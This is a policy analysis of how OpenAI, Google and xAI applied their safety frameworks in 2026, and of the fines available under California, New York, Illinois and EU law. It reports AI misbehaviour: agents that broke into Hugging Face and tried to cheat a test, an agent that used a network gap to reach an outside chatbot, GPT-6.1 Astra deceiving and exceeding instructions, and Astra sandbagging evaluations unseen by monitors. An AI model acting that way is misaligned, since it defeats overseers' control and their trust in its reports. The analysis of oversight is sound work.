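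OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution but interpreted the threshold's requirements leniently. With the same caution, it would have assumed the model had long-range autonomy until tests could rule it out. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing its interpretation, because outsiders might not have noticed the problem otherwise.

The meaning of the equal-treatment clause in government bonds also mattered only when somebody tried to apply it. A court decided what that clause meant, whereas OpenAI interpreted its own rule and released the model.

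### The first Critical model

OpenAI faced a harder test with Astra six months later. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, said this threshold sounded extremely high.

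Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In a separate exercise with experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI could have argued that this was not yet "many" systems, but it classified the model as Critical anyway. This is good evidence that OpenAI will apply a threshold even when the wording leaves room to avoid it.

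The evidence on the response is less clear. The 2025 text calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI listed new controls and paused only the Astra work that did not meet them. Whether this satisfied the text depends on whether that list counted as a specification. But the response was burdensome. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that many research tasks were still paused and that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

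OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. Part of that time was unrelated to the threshold. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", referring to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, and because the company then took extra time over safety. The threshold therefore probably delayed the release by a few weeks at most.

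OpenAI also judged for itself whether the safeguards were good enough. In a test of cyberattack jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so outsiders have no required score to compare it with. OpenAI's preparedness team used to assess such risks. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

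The threshold also took effect only once OpenAI noticed that Astra might have reached it. Until that summer, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools, and it extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use only after 7 August. If Astra had acquired its abilities weeks earlier, it would have been a Critical model without the safeguards the framework required during development.

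### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

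The framework tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. None of them covers deception, so GPT-6.1 Astra did not cross a capability threshold by deceiving researchers. The framework may still have mattered indirectly, because if the new model was as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, it too met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI needed adequate safeguards against its misbehaviour before releasing it.

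OpenAI more likely stopped the release because of a newer internal standard. In August, it had announced that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. By September, models also had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI has not published the pass mark for either requirement, and Jain's reported explanation does not mention a capability threshold. On the public evidence, OpenAI based its decision on a judgement outside its written thresholds.

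OpenAI later described how such decisions work in a document published on 18 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short. The document makes the process clearer, but outsiders still cannot predict which results would lead OpenAI to do either.

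Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was costly, but the loss was limited because OpenAI still had other new products to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before. The planned model's main selling point was that it would work better without human help, and few companies would want to leave an agent unsupervised if it exceeds its instructions. OpenAI might therefore have held the model back for commercial reasons alone.

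The Hugging Face incident had also made another failure more damaging. OpenAI broadly paused training twice that year, first after Hugging Face and again after a second incident. In the second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because an agent in training had used a gap in the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the agent's work. Incidents seem to have slowed OpenAI at least as much as its thresholds did.

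### Google's evaluations of Deep Think

Google's dispute was about whether it had tested the right model. Deep Think is a mode of its Gemini models that uses more computing power on hard problems. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

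The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had also run further safety tests, and that these had found no reason to hold the update back. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, and Google gave it a separate model card, a document that describes a model and its test results. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, which would mean that users had access to an unannounced frontier model for a week.

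Gallagher compares Deep Think's score with the 31.1% that Gemini 3 Pro achieved in its ordinary mode, but part of that difference comes from the extra computing power Deep Think uses. The previous version of Deep Think, a like-for-like comparison, scored about 45%. The update improved on that by nearly 40 percentage points, which still looks like a material increase in performance. It does not show that Deep Think had become more dangerous, because abstract puzzles measure neither hacking nor knowledge of weapons. New evaluations are supposed to test whether it had.

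Google's two answers are different defences. If the old evaluations applied, Google did not need new ones. If it ran thorough new ones, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model and failed only to publish the results. Dated results that identified the exact model would settle the matter. Without them, outsiders know that Google did some testing but not whether the tests covered the dangers named in its framework.

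### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI chose a threshold that outsiders could check much more easily. Its August 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model that lied more than half of the time on a benchmark called MASK. The benchmark's designers first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then ask again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. A model that contradicts its own belief counts as dishonest, while one that is simply mistaken does not.

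The limit was not demanding. Grok 4, xAI's leading model at the time, already met it, with a dishonesty rate of 43% according to its model card. Yet within about a week xAI exceeded the limit by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to Gallagher. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

This argument has some merit, because MASK tests models in conversations that a coding tool will seldom have. But xAI's framework used the test to measure the risk of losing control of a model, and Gallagher argues that this risk is greater for models that act on a user's behalf, as coding agents do. A programmer who asks whether the code passed its tests also needs an honest answer. If xAI thought MASK unsuitable for coding models, it could have exempted them in the framework or chosen another test for them a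 week earlier.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison with the limit makes sense only if it is the rate of dishonesty. The result is too close to the line to mean much. If it came from 1,000 independent questions, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be about three percentage points either way, so the true rate could easily have been above 50%. The same calculation leaves no doubt about 71.9%.

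Earlier scores from the model's development would help to show whether xAI tried to get under the limit. If the rate had been 60% and xAI had delayed the release to bring it down, the limit would have changed xAI's behaviour. If 49% was the first result, the limit may have had no effect. The newer model was somewhat less honest than Grok 4, whose rate was 43%, and the limit allowed this.

### Promises that depend on competitors

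A company can also weaken its safeguards without breaking its framework. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* interpreted the provision as a sign of growing competitive pressure.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set conditions for adjusting the company's safeguard requirements. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

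Such a clause is reasonable in that blocking dangerous help on ChatGPT protects hardly anyone if anyone can already get it from a rival's model. But the clause makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on its least careful competitor. If each of the 11 other companies with a published policy had an independent 10% chance of releasing such a system in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 69%.

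OpenAI has apparently never announced an adjustment under this clause, which was part of the framework it applied to Astra. Because the clause requires OpenAI to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, the lack of an announcement is better evidence than usual that OpenAI has not used it. OpenAI could still reach a similar result by interpreting a requirement narrowly, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex, and it would not have to mention competitors.

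Google used looser language in the February 2025 version of its framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google could rely on this condition without announcing it, so outsiders would have more trouble telling whether it had. Google has apparently never cited the condition as its reason for omitting a safeguard.

OpenAI's oldest promise of this kind, in its 2018 charter, goes in the opposite direction. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with the project and start assisting it. The charter leaves the details to individual agreements but suggests a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

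OpenAI was still publishing the charter as a statement of its principles in 2025, and it has never announced that a rival met the condition. Perhaps none has, since OpenAI has itself been among the leading developers throughout. But to decide that one had, OpenAI would have to judge the rival's values, safety and chance of success, usually without access to its research, and any of the three judgements could give OpenAI a reason to carry on. Stopping would also mean giving up much of its business, and Gallagher values the company at $730 billion.

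Nobody outside OpenAI can hold it to this promise. Microsoft had a contract that let it bargain over the AGI clause, but a rival that OpenAI should be helping has no comparable agreement. OpenAI apparently has not published a procedure for assessing rivals or named anyone responsible for it. A company that took the promise seriously would probably have done both by 2026, when several developers were close together at the frontier. The charter's promise is therefore the most likely dead letter among the three companies' commitments, although the fact that it has never been triggered does not prove this.

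### What the cases suggest about higher thresholds

The table sorts the disputed and best-documented cases by how the company treated its written rule.

| Case | Treatment of the written rule | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level | Complied | OpenAI alone judged the safeguards sufficient |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49% | Complied | The score may owe nothing to the limit |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Reinterpreted | OpenAI says the text was ambiguous |
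| Updated Deep Think | Reinterpreted | Google may have carried out adequate tests in private |
| Grok Code Fast 1 at 71.9% | Ignored | xAI says the limit did not cover coding models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Stopped for other reasons | The framework's safeguard requirements may have contributed |

The companies complied in two of the five cases in which a written rule decided, or should have decided, what happened. If these cases were a random sample, the estimated compliance rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 85%. Counting Deep Think as compliance would raise the estimate to 60%, with an interval from about 15% to 95%. These intervals are too narrow, because the five cases come from three companies and the same few people may have made several of the decisions.

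The sample is not random either. The Midas Project looks for violations, so the sample tends to leave out cases like the safeguards that OpenAI introduced when its models reached the High level in biology, which attracted no comparable dispute. It also leaves out breaches that the companies kept quiet about. These omissions bias the rate in opposite directions, and an outsider has no good way to estimate which effect is larger.

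The cost of complying is a better guide than the average. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is partial evidence against this, since it delayed one model for weeks and cancelled the release of another while competing with Anthropic and Google. But neither decision took OpenAI out of the market, and the cancellation did not depend on a published threshold.

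The Critical threshold for self-improvement could require a far greater sacrifice. One of its conditions is that AI has progressed about five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. The framework would then require OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, just when it would lose the most progress from each month of delay. None of the six cases involved a comparable sacrifice, so they give some reason to believe that OpenAI would accept another delay of a few weeks, but very little reason to believe that it would accept a delay of a year.

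OpenAI might also fail to recognise that a model had reached the threshold. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors detecting it. Astra did this when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found it less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. But a later model might underperform without being pushed.

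## Fines in law for frontier AI developers

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have attached fines to duties that AI developers used to set for themselves. The maximum European fine is hundreds of times higher than the American fines, which are tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue.

### What the laws allow

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on large frontier developers, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Each violation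 carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state's attorney general can sue to collect.

New York and Illinois copied much of this. The current version of New York's RAISE Act, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The governor of Illinois signed a law with the same maximums on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party.

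Legislators had considered much larger fines. The California Legislature cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing it. New York cut its own maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied fines to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum at 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

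The European Union's AI Act covers providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks. *Article 101* of the Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and give it a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

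| Law | Fines possible from | Maximum fine | Known enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Not yet in force |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start a year later | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Not yet in force |
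| European Union, AI Act | 2 August 2026 for model providers | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information, but no known fine |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the obvious first case for California under SB 53. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model in February 2026 without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required, but the attorney general has apparently not announced a case. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so OpenAI's good faith would not settle the matter. The attorney general would still have to persuade a court that OpenAI had misread its framework. Suing so wealthy a company could cost the state more than the $1 million it might recover for a single violation, which gives the attorney general a reason to wait for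 a clearer breach.

### The fines compared with revenue

Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in spring 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, based on its sales at the time. At that rate, the company would earn enough to pay California's maximum fine in about 26 minutes. The European maximum, 3% of revenue, would be $600 million, or 11 days of sales. If revenue doubled, California's maximum would equal 13 minutes of sales, while the European maximum would rise to $1.2 billion.

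The European maximum is also based on the previous year's turnover, so it is a smaller share of a growing company's current turnover. A company whose turnover grew from $10 billion to $20 billion in a year could be fined at most $300 million, or 1.5% of its current turnover.

Suppose a company with a steady $20 billion in yearly revenue could gain $50 million, about 3% of one month's revenue, by releasing a model before finishing the safeguards it had promised. The table uses the maximum fine for one violation and shows how large an expected loss of reputation (R) would be needed to deter the company.

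| Chance of detection (p) | Chance of punishment once detected (q) | Expected fine, SB 53 | Expected fine, AI Act | R needed, SB 53 | R needed, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $1 million | $600 million | $49 million | None |
| 50% | 50% | $250,000 | $150 million | $49.75 million | None |
| 25% | 20% | $50,000 | $30 million | $49.95 million | $20 million |
| 10% | 10% | $10,000 | $6 million | $49.99 million | $44 million |

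Under SB 53, even perfect enforcement would hardly change the company's decision. Under the AI Act, the fine alone would be enough to deter the company if the chance of being caught and fined exceeded about 8%. But the 3% fine is the maximum, and when setting a fine the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and any commitments the company made under a code of practice. If the company expected a tenth of the maximum, or $60 million, that chance would have to exceed 83%.

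SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so an attorney general might treat one episode as several violations and seek a fine for each. From 2028, a company that failed to follow its framework could also be fined by all three states at once, for a total of up to $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one. Either American total would still be far below the $50 million gain.

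The fine makes a difference only within a correspondingly narrow range of gains. If R is $40 million and the combined chance of detection and punishment is 25%, California's fine matters only to a company that would gain between $40 million and $40.25 million. The European maximum matters to one that would gain between $40 million and $190 million.

But a lawsuit can do more damage than the fine. Suppose a company would lose another $300 million in business if a court found that it had lied about a dangerous model. With the same 25% chance, the expected cost of the case would be about $75 million, more than the $50 million gain. SB 53 could therefore deter a company that cares about its reputation, if the attorney general is willing to sue and customers pay attention.

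A first case might also influence other developers, as a single fine did among American paper mills. But a company that saw a competitor pay $1 million and carry on as before might conclude that breaking the law costs little.

Losing access to the European market would be a heavier penalty than any fine. If a company with $20 billion in revenue earned a fifth of it in Europe, six months without access would cost it about $2 billion in sales, over three times the maximum fine. European businesses that relied on its models would suffer too, so the Commission might hesitate to cut off access.

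### How regulators would find a breach

The July break-in at Hugging Face came to light days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's models had used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and were trying to cheat on a test. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. This happened because the Commission was relying on a company to reveal its own failure, not because it lacked the power to impose fines.

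California might not have received a report, because it is debatable whether the break-in met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The law defines these incidents mainly by their consequences, such as death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. Earlier drafts covered more incidents, but legislators narrowed several categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

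The Commission's first formal step was to send questions to model providers. The lawyer Mätzler dates them to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, asked extra questions of providers whose models pose *systemic risk*, meaning possible large-scale harm across the EU. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that more than 30 companies received requests, but dates them to 1 September. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents some of the providers.

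These requests have some force because the Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer without proving that its model is dangerous. They are the first step in enforcement, and an outsider can learn a good deal from what the Commission does next. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their recent safety incidents, asking how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The follow-up suggests that the Commission is taking the incidents seriously, but it was still asking how many there had been four months after the Hugging Face break-in.

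The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. If each evaluation took six of them two months, the unit could complete at most 36 a year, or about one for each company that Mills counts. The large developers release several models a year, and the unit also has to prepare its methods and follow up on the results. In an open letter described by Uuk, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to learn to check claims about computing power and test results, and to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary.

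Employees may be a better source of information than inspectors. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and separate channels for public complaints and for companies that build products on other developers' models. Under SB 53, developers may not use contracts to stop certain employees from reporting violations or serious dangers to the attorney general.

However, SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. An engineer on another team who noticed a breach would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and might not know that it applied.

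The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will add auditors, who may not have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the result. Both rules address part of the problem that made Gujarat's pollution audits unreliable. But Illinois has not copied the reforms that made those audits more accurate. Each developer will still choose and pay its auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year.

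California's public records law exempts incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and developers' assessments of the risks from internal use. The state will start publishing anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblowers' reports in January 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether a year had no incidents or whether officials received several reports and decided not to sue.

### Separate documents for legal compliance

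The clearest change in companies' behaviour so far is in the documents they publish. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI published a compliance document in May 2026 alongside its Preparedness Framework.

Gallagher criticises Anthropic's compliance framework for being much thinner than its scaling policy. The framework defines levels of risk but does not commit the company to particular safeguards when a model reaches them. The detailed promises are therefore in the scaling policy, which Anthropic does not treat as legally binding, while the binding framework leaves the company a great deal of discretion. Perfect compliance with the framework would show little about whether Anthropic kept the promises in its scaling policy.

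Anthropic's decision to write a separate document is still some evidence that the law matters to it. A company that expected SB 53 to go unenforced could have submitted its existing policy and ignored the legal risk. Anthropic may also have wanted to keep revising its voluntary policy without legal complications, or its lawyers may have been cautious. Either way, the law seems to have influenced what the company wrote, but perhaps by encouraging it to promise less where a promise could be enforced.

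The separation may not protect Anthropic completely. SB 53 defines a framework so broadly that a court might count the scaling policy as one too. The law also bans developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk in any document. But such a case would be hard to win. METR called the wording of the August risk report misleading, but even there Anthropic could argue that it had acted reasonably and in good faith.

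A developer can also change the framework that SB 53 requires it to have. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but it does not have to show that the new version is as safe. It can apparently act on the change before anyone outside the company has read it. If Anthropic had used its scaling policy as its SB 53 framework, it could still have withdrawn its implied promise to pause, as it did in February 2026. It published the new text and its reasons anyway.

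Published frameworks are weak evidence that the fines changed anything, because the leading developers had published theirs before any of these fines could apply. xAI may be a partial exception, since it published its full framework in August 2025, the month the AI Act's duties for model providers began. But by then it was already late on its Seoul promise to publish one.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. The companies may have expected the laws to require little that they were not already doing. They may also have wanted competitors to have to pay for safeguards that they were already paying for themselves. Illinois's audits will probably be a more demanding test than the duty to publish, because they will give outsiders an independent account of where each company fell short.

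Defenders of these laws think critics expect the wrong thing from them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that regulate too early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives officials a way to check it. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

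On this view, the fine should be compared with what a company gains by hiding information, rather than with what it gains by releasing a dangerous model. The gain from hiding information is often much smaller. If leaving an embarrassing test result out of a report would save a company $200,000 in extra work and bad publicity, a $1 million fine with a 25% chance of being imposed would be enough to deter it. The same fine would not be enough if the result threatened to delay a major release.

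The defence also depends on officials checking what companies tell them. The Carnegie report acknowledges that California needs better ways to evaluate models and has to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. Several people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Californian office that receives incident reports. They know the subject well, but some now have an interest in how strictly the state applies the law.

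Gallagher replies that checking compliance achieves little if the standards are weak. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to follow. Gallagher prefers the system used for company accounts, in which an independent body writes the standards under a regulator's supervision. The Carnegie report's approach may still produce the evidence such a body would need. But companies that can choose what to promise have little reason to make the promises that would be hardest to keep.

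### What the first months can show

The lack of European fines by December 2026 is almost no evidence about whether the Commission will impose them. Suppose a regulator determined to impose fines had a 5% chance of completing a case in its first four months, and one that never intended to fine anybody had no chance. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would, after four months without a fine, still put the chance that the regulator was determined at about 49%.

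Complex cases may take years. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a five-year limit on its power to impose fines relating to certain AI products, including those built into large online platforms. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, explains that six kinds of investigative step would each restart the period, up to a total of ten years. The draft does not cover fines on model providers, but it suggests the timescale the Commission has in mind.

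The lack of a lawsuit in California is slightly more informative, because SB 53 has been in force for 11 months and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gave the attorney general a possible case. If an attorney general determined to enforce the law would have had a 20% chance of announcing a lawsuit by now, and an uninterested one a 1% chance, the probability that the attorney general is determined would fall from 50% to about 45%. That is still a small change, and an investigation could be under way in private.

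Developers may also doubt that the state laws will last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and Mills reports that a draft bill in the House of Representatives would suspend state rules on AI development for three years. If a company thinks there is a 40% chance that Congress will block a case before it ends, a 50% chance of punishment falls to 30%. The threat might therefore weaken even if California's attorney general fully intends to enforce the law.

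The laws' effect will be difficult to measure by comparing companies, because the leading developers all sell in the same markets and face the same rules. SB 53 does allow one useful comparison, between the larger companies and developers that have trained a sufficiently large model but earn less than $500 million a year. Both groups must report critical incidents and publish basic information about new models, but the law's fines apply only to the larger companies.

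The smaller companies have some of the same duties without the same penalty. There may be only a few of them, and they will have fewer lawyers and less public attention, so a difference in reporting between the groups would not prove that the fine caused it. But if the smaller companies report just as promptly and fully, the $1 million fine is probably not the main reason the larger ones do.
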